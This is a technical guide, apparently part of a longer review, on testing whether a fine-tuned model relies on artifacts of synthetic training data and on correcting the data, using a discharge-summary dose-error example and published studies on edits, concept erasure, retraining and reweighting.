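Overlap helps developers decide which features to test first. It is not sufficient evidence that the task model relies on an artifact, because the two models may use different aspects of the same words. A task model can also rely on an artifact without any overlap, as when it depends entirely on mark B and a pooled discriminator does not use it.

Some features both identify the source and are sound evidence for the answer. In the running example, a discriminator can recognise synthetic summaries by their many tenfold overdoses. The task model should use these overdoses too, because a tenfold overdose is an error wherever it occurs. The harm comes from the errors that the task model never learned to find, and removing the overdoses from the training data would add tenfold overdoses to those errors.

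None of these comparisons involves changing a case and checking whether the task model's answer changes. Until developers do that, they can only suspect that the task model relies on a feature that both models appear to use.

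## Testing whether the trained model uses the artifact

A task model uses an artifact if changing the artifact but not the correct answer changes the model's output. To test this, developers have to intervene by editing cases, varying how strong the artifact is, erasing information inside the model, or retraining it. Editing cases takes the least effort and retraining the most, so it makes sense to start with edits.

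### Why only an intervention settles it

Suppose the task model wrongly flags 30% of the real error-free summaries that contain mark B (the sentence about a checked dose) and 12% of those that don't. Mark B may cause the difference, or staff may write that sentence mainly for patients who take many drugs, and the model may be reacting to the long drug lists. Neither comparing existing summaries nor finding an overlap between attributions can separate these two explanations.

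A classifier trained on chest X-rays may also treat a pacemaker as a sign of disease, because many patients with heart disease have one. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2023) points out that a difference in accuracy between images with and without a pacemaker could have other causes. For example, if pacemakers often appear with text markers, we cannot tell from accuracy which of the two the classifier uses.

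An edit gives two versions of the same case that differ only in the artifact. The difference between the model's outputs is the effect of the artifact on that case:

effect on one case = f(case with the artifact) − f(same case without it)

Here f is the model's output, such as its estimated probability of an error. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls this the individual causal concept effect, and calls its average over all cases the causal concept effect.

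### Adding and removing the artifact

The candidate table already lists an edit for each artifact. For mark B, the developers could proceed as follows:

1. Select the real summaries that contain neither an error nor mark B. In the running example, there are 100.
2. Make two copies of each. In one, insert "The pharmacist checked the dose before discharge." In the other, insert a control sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "The patient received a leaflet before discharge."
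3. Run all three versions through the task model and count how many it flags.

The correct answer stays "no error" because all the doses are correct. The control sentence must appear equally often with both answers in the synthetic data, or it may be an artifact too. Using several wordings of each sentence guards against a result that depends on one odd phrase.

In this invented example, the developers also test the model as it was before fine-tuning:

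| Version of the 100 summaries | Flagged before fine-tuning | Flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 12% |
| With the control sentence | 22% | 14% |
| With mark B | 23% | 41% |
| Effect of mark B (mark B minus control) | 1 point | 27 points |

Mark B raises the fine-tuned model's false alarm rate from 12% to 41%. Inserting any sentence raises the rate by 2 points, so 27 of the 29 points are due to mark B itself.

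Because each summary appears in every version, the uncertainty depends only on the summaries whose result changes. Suppose the fine-tuned model flags 29 summaries only with mark B and 2 only with the control sentence. With b and c for these two counts and n for the number of summaries, the standard error of the effect is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(31 − 7.29) / 100 = 4.9 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 37 points.

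Adding mark B to real summaries shows what mistakes it can cause. To measure how much of the model's score on synthetic summaries depends on the mark, the developers should also delete it from held-out synthetic summaries that contain an error. Suppose the model flags 96% of these summaries when they are intact, 61% without mark B, and 94% without another sentence of the same length. Mark B then accounts for 33 points of the model's success on them, the difference between 94% and 61%.

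#### Comparing the artifact with a real error

To judge whether 27 points is a lot, developers can compare it with the effect of a real error. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) allows this comparison. In each of four domains, the researchers made four versions of each of 100 correct responses: with and without a small error, and with and without a harmless label at the start. A program confirmed that the label never affected whether the response was correct.

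For the discharge summaries, an expert could change one dose in each of the 100 summaries to a wrong one. Invented results might be:

| | With the control sentence | With mark B |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 14% flagged | 41% flagged |
| One wrong dose | 58% flagged | 83% flagged |

A wrong dose raises the share of flagged summaries by 44 percentage points. Mark B, an irrelevant sentence, raises it by 27 points, about 60% of the effect of a real error. The table also shows a second kind of harm, missed errors. The model misses 42% of errors without mark B and 17% with it, and half of the real summaries with an error lack the mark.

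#### Edit tests on fine-tuned language models

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI and applied edit tests to them. They selected ten features that were statistically linked to an answer and wrote a short program to detect each one. GPT-4o then removed the feature from texts, the program confirmed the removal, and another language model checked that the correct answer had not changed. They counted a feature as used if removing it lowered the probability of the linked answer by more than 3 percentage points and the drop was significant.

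BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although that combination multiplied the odds of the linked answer by ten. A strong link in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it, and two models trained on the same data can use different features.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted an artifact by inserting a single date into every training text of one class. They fine-tuned language models on the training texts with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. At test time, they inserted a date into all 25,000 texts of both classes.

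| Model | Texts assigned to class 0 | Texts assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Fine-tuned with dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Fine-tuned with dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The dates pushed predictions towards whichever class they had accompanied in training, so a general reaction to inserted dates cannot explain the result.

### Before and after fine-tuning

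In the invented example, mark B had an effect of 1 point before fine-tuning and 27 afterwards, so fine-tuning accounts for 26 points. This comparison matters because a language model may have had the habit before it saw any synthetic case, in which case correcting the synthetic cases may not remove it.

Both situations occur in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), which tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model classified solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect, and the researchers added a sentence with the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct." In the other, the model classified people as attorneys or paralegals from their biographies, and gender was the possible shortcut.

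They fine-tuned the models on data that strongly linked the shortcut to the answer. In the biographies, 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women. They then tested the models on cases with the same link and on cases with the link reversed. The table gives the average AUC, where a value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank cases the wrong way round.

| Task | Model | Same link | Reversed link |
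|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, user's opinion | Before fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.113 |
| Maths, user's opinion | After fine-tuning | 0.964 | 0.077 |
| Occupation, gender | Before fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.762 |
| Occupation, gender | After fine-tuning | 0.992 | 0.378 |

The models followed the user's opinion on maths before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made little difference. On the occupation task, gender had a small effect that fine-tuning made large. Anyone who had tested only the fine-tuned models might have blamed the training data in both cases.

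The comparison can show that fine-tuning changed the model, but not that the artifact was responsible, because any training on discharge summaries could make a model more sensitive to sentences about doses. A stricter comparison would use a model fine-tuned on real summaries, in which mark B is unrelated to errors. If a model flags almost nothing before fine-tuning, a modest change in its estimated probabilities may not produce a single new flag, so developers should compare probabilities as well as flags.

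### Looking for a graded response

If the task model uses an artifact, adding more of it should usually have a larger effect. Developers can insert one, two or three sentences about checked doses and compare the results with those from the same number of control sentences. If the share of false alarms rises from 41% to 55% and 62% while the control stays near 14%, chance is a less likely explanation than with a single comparison. A flat response is ambiguous because the effect may already have reached its maximum, as it nearly had with one date in the experiment by Mateos Salles and colleagues.

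#### How large a shift to expect

For a model that has learned the synthetic data perfectly, theory predicts the size of the effect. It is easiest to state in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of an error. Matton and colleagues show that if the artifact is independent of the rest of the text once the answer is known, it adds a constant to the log-odds:

λ(s) = ln(P(s | error) / P(s | no error))

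Here s is the state of the artifact, present or absent. In the synthetic summaries, λ for mark B is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 when the mark is present and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 when it is absent, so inserting the mark should raise the log-odds by 4.39.

A summary with an estimated 2% probability of an error would move to 62% and be flagged, while one at 0.1% would move only to 7.5% and stay unflagged. The number of new flags therefore depends on how sure the model was to begin with, whereas the average change in log-odds measures how much the model relies on mark B. If the measured change is 1, the model uses mark B much less than the synthetic data would justify.

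#### Chest X-rays with pacemakers removed

Another version of the test, which takes more computation, varies the strength of the link between artifact and label in the training data and trains a task model at each strength. Weng and colleagues did this for an enlarged heart, using chest X-rays from CheXpert. They built three training sets in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the images with an enlarged heart also showed a pacemaker. In the 50% set, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis.

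They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on each of the three sets and tested all three classifiers on the same balanced images. They then used an image generator to remove the pacemaker from each test image that had one and add one to each image that didn't. The table shows how this changed each classifier's confidence that the heart was enlarged.

| Enlarged hearts with a pacemaker in training | AUC, same link as in training | AUC, balanced test set | Change after removing the pacemaker | Change after adding one | Average size of change |
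|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |

The effect grows with the strength of the link, as expected if the classifiers learned to use the pacemaker. The classifier trained on balanced data is a control, because it received the same edited images. If removing a pacemaker had also made the heart look smaller, this classifier's confidence should have fallen too, but on average it hardly changed.

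The last column is harder to interpret because it ignores the direction of each change. It is 0.12 even for the balanced classifier, which had no link to exploit, so the edits changed individual predictions in both directions anyway. Someone who saw only the middle classifier's 0.15 might attribute all of it to reliance on pacemakers.

A second experiment shows why developers should test both adding and removing the artifact. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. When every training image with a collapsed lung showed a drain, removing drains lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. The removal may have left traces of the drain, or the classifier may have been able to detect the collapsed lung from other signs in the images.

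#### Graded links in text

Matton and colleagues also varied the strength of the link. When the link was reversed in the test data, the AUC on the maths task was 0.783 after training without a link, 0.585 with a 75% link and 0.077 with a 95% link. For occupation, it was 0.950, 0.837 and 0.378. But the reversed link in each test set was as strong as the link in training, so the test also became harder as the training link became stronger. Using one test set for all the models, as Weng and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

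The number of trainable weights can also change the response. Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on film reviews and measured how much better it did on test reviews that contained the planted token. With one token per review, this advantage grew with the LoRA rank, which determines the number of trainable weights. When planted tokens made up 10% of the words, a higher rank generally reduced the advantage. Developers should therefore test the configuration they intend to use.

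### Erasing a direction inside the task model

Developers can't cleanly edit out some artifacts, such as a style that runs through the whole text. They can instead remove information about the text's source, real or synthetic, from the model's activations and see whether its answers change. *Iterative null-space projection* trains a linear classifier to predict the source from the activations, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than chance.

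*LEACE* (2023) describes a method that needs only one step. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can't beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activations. For a concept with two values, the formula is

r(x) = x − σ σᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (σᵀ Σ⁻¹ σ)

where x is the list of activations, μ their mean, Σ their covariance matrix, and σ the covariance of each activation with the concept. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least.

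In the earlier example with noise, the first activation is the source plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best source classifier subtracts the second from the first. Projecting that direction out replaces both activations with their average, which is the noise plus half the source. A second round removes the remaining source and the noise with it, leaving nothing. LEACE instead replaces the first activation with the second, which removes the source and keeps the noise.

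#### Choosing what to erase

Erasing the pooled source direction would leave mark B untouched, because LEACE removes only differences between averages. Developers should instead label the cases by whether they contain mark B and erase the direction for that label.

They should also fit the eraser on cases in which the mark is unrelated to the answer, such as edited pairs or the real summaries. In the synthetic summaries, the correlation between mark B and an error is 0.8. If one activation encodes the answer and another encodes the mark, each as +1 or −1, LEACE would subtract 0.8 times the mark from the answer. For a summary with both the error and the mark, the activation for the answer would drop from 1 to 0.2. The task model might then fail because the eraser had removed most of the answer, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the mark.

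Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the features that BERT relied on, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points. The features were linked to the answers in that dataset, so erasing them may also have removed other information that BERT used to predict the answers. The fall therefore does not show how much of BERT's accuracy came from the features alone.

#### Comparing with random directions

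Removing any direction may damage a model, so developers need to repeat the erasure with random directions. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a feature as used only if the model encodes it, erasing it lowers performance significantly after correction for multiple testing, and the drop is larger than for a random subspace. As another control, the paper pairs each case with a different case's feature value before fitting the eraser.

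*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which erasing the direction for how extended an object is lowered the measured score by 0.054, while an eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by 0.011.

Erasing a random direction is a lenient control because that direction usually accounts for little of the variance in the activations. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it accounts for 1/4,096 of the variance on average, and the artifact's direction may account for far more. A fairer control is to erase a harmless feature, such as whether the summary mentions a leaflet, whose direction accounts for about as much variance as the artifact's.

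Developers can get a more specific result by combining erasure with the edit test. If inserting mark B has an effect of 27 points in the intact model, 6 points after they erase the mark's direction, and 25 to 28 points after they erase control directions, then most of the effect depends on the mark's direction.

If erasure changes nothing, the model may still use the artifact. LEACE hides a concept only from linear classifiers, and later layers of a network are not linear. In the astronomy model, one attention step after the erasure, the property was almost as easy to read from the activations as before. *LEACE* therefore also describes *concept scrubbing*, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn. Even when the effect is clear, such experiments test only whether a model uses a concept, not how, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes.

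Another option is to change the model's weights, as *SWEET* (2026) does to suppress reasoning models' reliance on irrelevant information. It uses edited problems to locate where the models rely on that information. Across five models and five benchmarks, average accuracy rose on both the original and the edited problems, and the gap between them shrank. Results got worse for some combinations of model and benchmark, and the tests covered only irrelevant information in mathematical reasoning.

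### Retraining with the artifact randomised

The tests so far show whether an artifact affects the model's answers. To measure how much it lowers accuracy on real cases, developers can remove the link between the artifact and the label from the training data and retrain the model. For mark B, they insert or delete the sentence until it appears in half of the synthetic summaries with an error and half of those without.

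They also need a control training set, in which they randomise a harmless sentence with the same number of edits. Both sets then contain equally many edited summaries. Since results vary between training runs, they should train several models on each. Averaged over five runs, the invented results might be:

| Training data | Accuracy on synthetic summaries | Accuracy on 400 real summaries | Effect of inserting mark B |
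|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 71% | 27 points |
| Control sentence randomised | 95% | 72% | 26 points |
| Mark B randomised | 86% | 79% | 2 points |

Randomising mark B raised accuracy on real summaries by 7 points more than the control did, and this difference estimates how much the link had reduced accuracy. Accuracy on the original synthetic summaries fell by 9 points because the model could no longer use mark B there. A developer who looked only at the synthetic score would have concluded that the change made the model worse.

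Matton and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned their models on data in which the shortcut was unrelated to the answer. The table gives the average AUC.

| Task | Shortcut in training | Test data with the original link | Test data without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Linked to the answer | 0.964 | 0.583 |
| Maths | Unrelated | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Occupation | Linked to the answer | 0.992 | 0.793 |
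| Occupation | Unrelated | 0.956 | 0.950 |

The models trained without a link did much better on test data without one than the models trained with a link, so the shortcut had kept the latter from learning the task as well as they could. Each model was trained only once, though averaging over six models makes the figures steadier.

### Edits that change the answer or leave traces

An edit test assumes that the edit doesn't change the correct answer. "The pharmacist corrected the dose" would violate this assumption, because it suggests that there was an error. An expert should therefore read a sample of the edited cases. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their edited texts and found that 94 had kept the correct answer. If the same share applied to inserting mark B, up to 6 of the 27 points could be justified changes. Because the sample is small, the true share of faulty edits could be as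 high as 12%.

Image generators can make this mistake systematically. If most of the pacemakers in a generator's training images belong to diseased patients, removing a pacemaker may also remove signs of the disease. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only diseased images to train the classifier that guides the edits, and by confining each edit to a small region. They report that their method still sometimes changes more than it should.

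Edits can also introduce new oddities, and the task model may react to those. Matton and colleagues could swap the opinion sentences in the maths task directly, but they needed a language model to change the gender in a biography. A second model judged each rewrite, and automatic checks confirmed, for example, that it was between 0.75 and 1.3 times the length of the original and that no word for the profession remained.

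A *no-op edit* measures what the editor itself adds. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the researchers told their image editor to preserve the content, then looked for differences between the original and the result. For discharge summaries, a language model could rewrite each text without adding or removing mark B. If this alone raises the share of false alarms by 10 percentage points, the developers should subtract that increase or find a cleaner edit.

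When no edit is clean enough, developers can compare each case with a similar unedited one that differs in the feature. Toker and colleagues tested this *matching* on synthetic texts for which they could calculate reference effects, including a disease-detection task. Matching cases by a fine-tuned model's representations gave better estimates overall than erasure or edits by a language model, but the estimates still had much room for improvement. The matched cases may also differ in other ways, because matching is not an intervention.

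### Artifacts that back each other up

If two artifacts point to the same answer, removing one may change nothing because the other is enough. Suppose the generator also tends to end summaries that contain an error with "Continue all medication as listed." The results for such summaries might be:

| Removed from synthetic summaries with an error | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% |
| Mark B | 95% |
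| Closing sentence | 95% |
| Both | 58% |

Testing the two artifacts one at a time would suggest that the model uses neither. Developers should first remove all candidates together. If the result changes, they can put the artifacts back one at a time to see which are enough to restore the original result. This problem is smaller when developers add artifacts to real cases, because real cases contain fewer artifacts that could mask the effect.

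Joint removal has the opposite weakness, because it attributes the group's effect to every artifact in it. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several features at once and say that their figures are upper limits for each feature. On a dataset of online comments, all ten of their features passed the joint test with BERT, but one failed when they removed it alone.

Backup may also explain one of their null results. They tested 13 features, mostly emotive words, in classifiers that decide whether a film review is positive, and found no evidence that the classifiers used any of them. They had expected this, since such words express what the classifier should detect. But the edits had to keep each review as positive or negative as before, so other words with the same message remained. The result therefore shows that the classifiers did not depend on any single word, but they may still have used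 such words.

### Too few real cases

Developers need only a few cases to detect a large effect. If inserting mark B has an effect of 27 points and the flag changes on 31% of summaries, about 30 summaries give an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level. If the effect is 5 points and the flag changes on 10% of summaries, developers need about 310 summaries for the same chance.

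Edit tests can use real cases that no expert has labeled, because the developers only need to know that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. They can insert mark B into thousands of unlabeled summaries and measure the average change in log-odds. They still need labels to tell false alarms from errors that the model correctly finds, and to measure accuracy after retraining.

The bootstrap has to resample patients and keep all versions of each patient's summaries together, because ten edited versions of one summary do not count as ten independent cases. Matton and colleagues did the equivalent for maths by resampling problems and keeping both solutions to each problem together.

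### What each pattern of results warrants

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Mark B changes answers much more than the control sentence, but only after fine-tuning | The task model learned to use mark B during fine-tuning |
| Mark B has the same effect before and after fine-tuning | The model already had the habit, and correcting the synthetic cases may not remove it |
| Mark B and the control sentence have the same large effect | The model reacts to inserted text in general, and the test says nothing about mark B |
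| The log-odds change but few flags do | The model uses mark B, but seldom enough to change its answer at this threshold |
| Adding mark B to real cases matters, removing it from synthetic ones does not | The model uses mark B, but the synthetic cases contain other evidence or other artifacts that are sufficient |
| No effect in either direction, with a narrow confidence interval | The model depends little on this form of the artifact, though other wordings may still affect it |
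| Erasure has no more effect than the controls | There is no sign that the model uses the artifact in linear form at that layer |
| Randomising mark B raises accuracy on real cases more than the control training does | The link harmed the model, and the difference estimates by how much |
| Randomising mark B removes its effect but does not raise accuracy on real cases | Mark B did little harm on these cases, or the model now uses another artifact |

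Developers should decide before the test how large an effect would matter. With thousands of unlabeled summaries, even a shift of half a point can be statistically significant. With only 20 summaries, a shift of 10 points may not be significant, even though it could mean a false alarm in one of every ten error-free summaries that contain the mark.

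## Correcting the training data and checking the correction

Once an edit test shows that the task model uses an artifact, developers can change how the generator writes cases, select or reweight existing synthetic cases, or add real ones. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from software defects, where adding real bugs has so far brought larger gains than making synthetic bugs more realistic. However, the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

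### Changing how the generator writes

Forbidding an artifact can backfire. Suppose the developers tell the generator not to include a sentence saying that somebody checked the dose (mark B) in summaries with an error. The sentence then occurs only in error-free summaries, and the task model may learn that it means "no error". Half of the real summaries with an error contain the sentence, so the model would miss errors. If the developers forbid the sentence everywhere, the task model never learns that it is uninformative. It is better to prompt the generator to include the sentence in half of the summaries with an error and half of those without, as in the real data.

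Balancing works only for artifacts that the developers have identified. Changing how the summaries are generated can also remove links between the answer and artifacts that nobody has noticed. The generator can write all summaries from the same prompt, and a second step can then pick half of them at random and make one dose wrong in each. This way, the rest of the text cannot depend on the answer. The second step should also change a dose in each of the other summaries, from one correct value to another, because traces of the edit could otherwise reveal the answer.

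Errors can also arise by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared planted and accidental bugs made by a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. For planted bugs, they told the agent to introduce a subtle bug into a program. For accidental ones, they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test then failed.

The language model Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on 5,621 successful bug repairs from two older collections, then on about 1,200 more repairs from a single source. It was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub.

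| Source of the additional repairs | Solved, average of three runs | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| Bugs from reversed human edits | 50.7% | 36.6% |
| Bugs from an older synthetic collection | 50.5% | 36.6% |
| Bugs planted by the agent | 49.9% | 33.0% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% | 39.4% |

Accidental bugs gave the highest score, but it was only 2 points above the score for planted bugs, or about 10 of the 500 problems. The standard error of a single score is also about 2 points. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, adding accidental bugs lowered the average from 41.1% to 40.4%.

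The accidental bugs were also less realistic in the size of the code changes that introduced them. These changes averaged 4,376 tokens (short pieces of text) across 4.2 files, compared with 394 tokens and 1.2 files for the real problems and 435 tokens and 1.3 files for planted bugs. A discriminator that used only size would probably tell accidental bugs from real ones more easily than it would planted bugs, yet the accidental bugs were at least as useful for training the larger model. Their mix of bug types was closer to the real one, which may have mattered more than size. They were also harder to repair, which could make them better training material.

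This method needs an automatic way to detect accidental errors. Tests can do this for programs, but an expert would have to read each discharge summary, which is the work that synthetic cases are supposed to save.

Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, made generated bugs more realistic by putting real ones in the prompt. They had 170 real pairs of Java methods, each pair being a method that caused a runtime exception and its repaired version. Each prompt showed one or two pairs, marked the lines the developer had changed, and usually gave a target length. After validation, they had 4,275 generated pairs. They also removed all comments, because a comment such as "added null check" would reveal which version was repaired.

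To measure the effect of this prompt, they had GPT-4o generate methods with one type of bug, with and without the real examples and target length. Half of the methods generated without them had three statements or fewer, while the median with them was nine statements, the same as for real methods. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between generated and real lengths, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, fell from 0.63 to 0.20. A discriminator that applies a single length threshold can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 1/2 plus half this distance, so this maximum fell from about 82% to 60%.

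Other differences remained. When the real examples had more than 25 statements, the generated methods were typically about 81% as long. Generated methods with a null-pointer bug contained 0.07 type conversions per method, compared with 0.46 in real ones. A new discriminator could use either difference.

Eslamloo and Roy did not train a bug detector on the less realistic methods, so the study doesn't show whether the closer match improved accuracy on real bugs. Seven kinds of detector trained on the realistic methods had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.61 on real methods. A detector trained on real methods reached only about 0.64, so the low scores are due in large part to the difficulty of the task.

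### Keeping the synthetic cases closest to real ones

If a generated set mixes realistic and unrealistic cases, developers can keep only the realistic ones. Alrashedy, Hellendoorn and Orso (2023), in *Learning Defect Prediction from Unrealistic Data*, tested this on about 307,000 Python functions from a collection with synthetic bugs. They converted every function into an embedding, measured its distance to the nearest of 4,578 functions from a real collection, and kept the closest 10%, 25%, 50% or 75%. They then trained two pretrained code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, on each subset and afterward on real functions. For comparison, they repeated the training with random subsets of the same size. The table gives accuracy on real functions, half of which contained a bug.

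| Synthetic functions used | CodeBERT, random | CodeBERT, closest | CodeT5, random | CodeT5, closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | | 50.0% | |
| 10% | 57.4% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| 25% | 55.9% | 61.1% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| 50% | 58.5% | 60.7% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| 75% | 57.2% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| All | 58.5% | | 59.4% | |

The closest functions did better than random ones in six of eight comparisons. The published accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 458 functions, which would give each a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the test set was that size, the largest gain, 5.2 points, represents 24 functions. The best selection beat using all the synthetic functions by 2.6 points for CodeBERT and 1.1 for CodeT5. These results suggest that selection helps a little, but chance could account for much of the difference.

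Selecting functions by distance may also favor those that resemble the real ones in subject or style, regardless of their bugs, because one wrong variable hardly changes the embedding of a whole function. Selection also cannot supply missing cases, and Alrashedy and colleagues found groups of real functions that had no synthetic ones nearby. Developers who select cases should do so separately for each answer, because otherwise the mix of answers may shift.

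### Reweighting by the discriminator's score

Selection gives each synthetic case a weight of 1 or 0. With *reweighting*, cases that look more realistic count more in training, and a discriminator can supply the weights. Let p(x) be the probability of case x among real cases and q(x) its probability among synthetic ones. If the two classes are equal in size, the ideal discriminator's probability that x is real is

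D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The probability that x is synthetic is then 1 − D(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Dividing the first by the second gives the weight:

w(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p(x) / q(x)

A case that is three times as common in reality as in the synthetic data gets a weight of 3. If p(x) is how common case x is in reality and q(x) is how common it is in the synthetic data, its weight is p(x)/q(x). With these weights, the average training loss on synthetic cases equals the average loss on real ones, because q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x) for every x that the generator can produce. If the discriminator was trained on unequal numbers of real and synthetic cases without correcting for this, developers have to multiply its real-to-synthetic ratio by the number of synthetic cases divided by the number of real ones.

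Correcting for mark B requires giving the discriminator the answers. Among summaries with an error, 90% of the synthetic ones and 50% of the real ones contain the mark, so synthetic summaries with the mark get a weight of 50/90 = 0.56 and those without it get 50/10 = 5. Among error-free summaries, the weights are reversed. After this weighting, the mark no longer predicts the answer. A pooled discriminator that can't recognise errors would give every summary the same weight.

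#### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make the training set less informative. If the losses on individual cases are independent and have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². An unweighted average of n cases has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

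Correcting for mark B gives 1,800 summaries a weight of 0.56 and 200 a weight of 5, so the effective sample size is 720. Correcting only for the harmless mark A (the spelling "milligrams") would give 1,600 summaries a weight of 0.25 and 400 a weight of 4, for an effective sample size of 615. Correcting for both would reduce it to about 220. Developers should therefore standardise harmless differences first, for example by writing "mg" in both sources.

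Strong separation makes the loss much worse. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 summaries have a weight of 1 (D = 0.5) and the other 1,900 have a weight of 0.01 (D of about 0.01):

- The sum of the weights is 100 + 1,900 × 0.01 = 119.
- The sum of their squares is 100 + 1,900 × 0.0001 = 100.19.
- The effective sample size is 119² / 100.19, or about 141.

The developers generated 2,000 summaries, but 100 of them now carry 84% of the total weight.

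If the generator can produce every kind of real case, the weights should average about 1, because the p(x) sum to 1. Here they average 119/2,000, or about 0.06. Either the discriminator's probabilities are wrong or the synthetic data lacks most kinds of real case, which reweighting can't create. The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem, because it stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same number.

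Small errors in scores near 1 also change the weights greatly. A score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. Developers should therefore score each case with a discriminator that was not trained on it, and check that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. They can also make the weights less extreme by taking their square roots. In the example, this raises the effective sample size to 707, but the 1,900 least realistic summaries then get two-thirds of the total weight.

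Even correct weights on the training cases may have little effect on a large task model, because a model that fits every case perfectly minimises the weighted loss whatever the weights are.

Developers can also use the weights to resample, keeping each case with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, this would keep about 119 summaries. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) cites work by Drayson and colleagues (2025) that uses detectors of machine-written text to resample towards more human-like text.

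### Adding real cases

Real cases can supply what the generator never produces. *How to Train Your Neural Bug Detector* (2023) compares training on real bugs, artificial bugs and mixtures of the two, using 33,000 real bug fixes. The best training method improved existing detectors by up to 170% on simple Python bugs. Few developers have 33,000 real cases, but He and colleagues also had good results with far fewer by training on synthetic bugs first and then on real ones.

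Adding a few real cases to a large synthetic set may change little. If the developers add 200 real summaries to the 2,000 synthetic ones, the rule "mark B means error" is still right for 1,900 of the 2,200, or 86%. If they give the two sources equal total weight, the rule is right for only 70% of the weighted total, so training puts more pressure on the task model to learn something else. As in any mixed training set, both sources need the same proportion of each answer.

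### Tuning the generator against a discriminator

Developers can also train the generator until a discriminator can no longer distinguish its output from real cases. Revising a prompt until the AUC falls does the same thing more slowly. Either way, the lower score may mean only that the output no longer has the features this particular discriminator used.

Pathak and Dufour (2023) demonstrated this in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* with StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces. In the first round, they trained generators in the usual way, then separate classifiers to recognise the generated images. In each later round, they trained new generators that also had to fool one classifier from every earlier round, then new classifiers. The table gives the share of generated images that the classifiers recognised. A lower FID is better.

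| Round | First round's classifiers | Newly trained classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 99.6% | 36.62 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 95.7% | 36.67 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 93.1% | 36.39 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 85.8% | 36.83 |

In the second round, the first round's classifiers were right about at least 95% of real images but missed nearly all the new synthetic faces, so their balanced accuracy was 49% to 51%. Anyone who relied on them would have concluded that the new faces were indistinguishable from real ones. New classifiers recognised nearly all of these faces as synthetic, because the generators had replaced one set of artifacts with another. The FID had hardly changed.

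The decline to 85.8% in the last round could have happened without the faces becoming more realistic. The new classifiers trained on images from 15 generators and had to recognise images from ten others, and Pathak and Dufour suggest that the artifacts had begun to differ from one generator to another. A classifier trained only on the output of the generator that developers use might still do better.

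Generators trained to fool one ResNet-50 network also fooled other ResNet-50 networks, which recognised only 5% of their images as synthetic, but Inception-v3, a different kind of network, recognised 51%. When the generators were trained to fool only the previous round's classifier, they again produced artifacts that the classifier from two rounds earlier could recognise.

Fooling a classifier can also make the cases worse. In a second experiment, with handwritten digits and a smaller generator, Pathak and Dufour could not fool classifiers left out of training without ruining the images. If a discriminator can't detect mark B's link to errors, tuning a generator against it provides no training signal to remove that link.

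### The acceptance check

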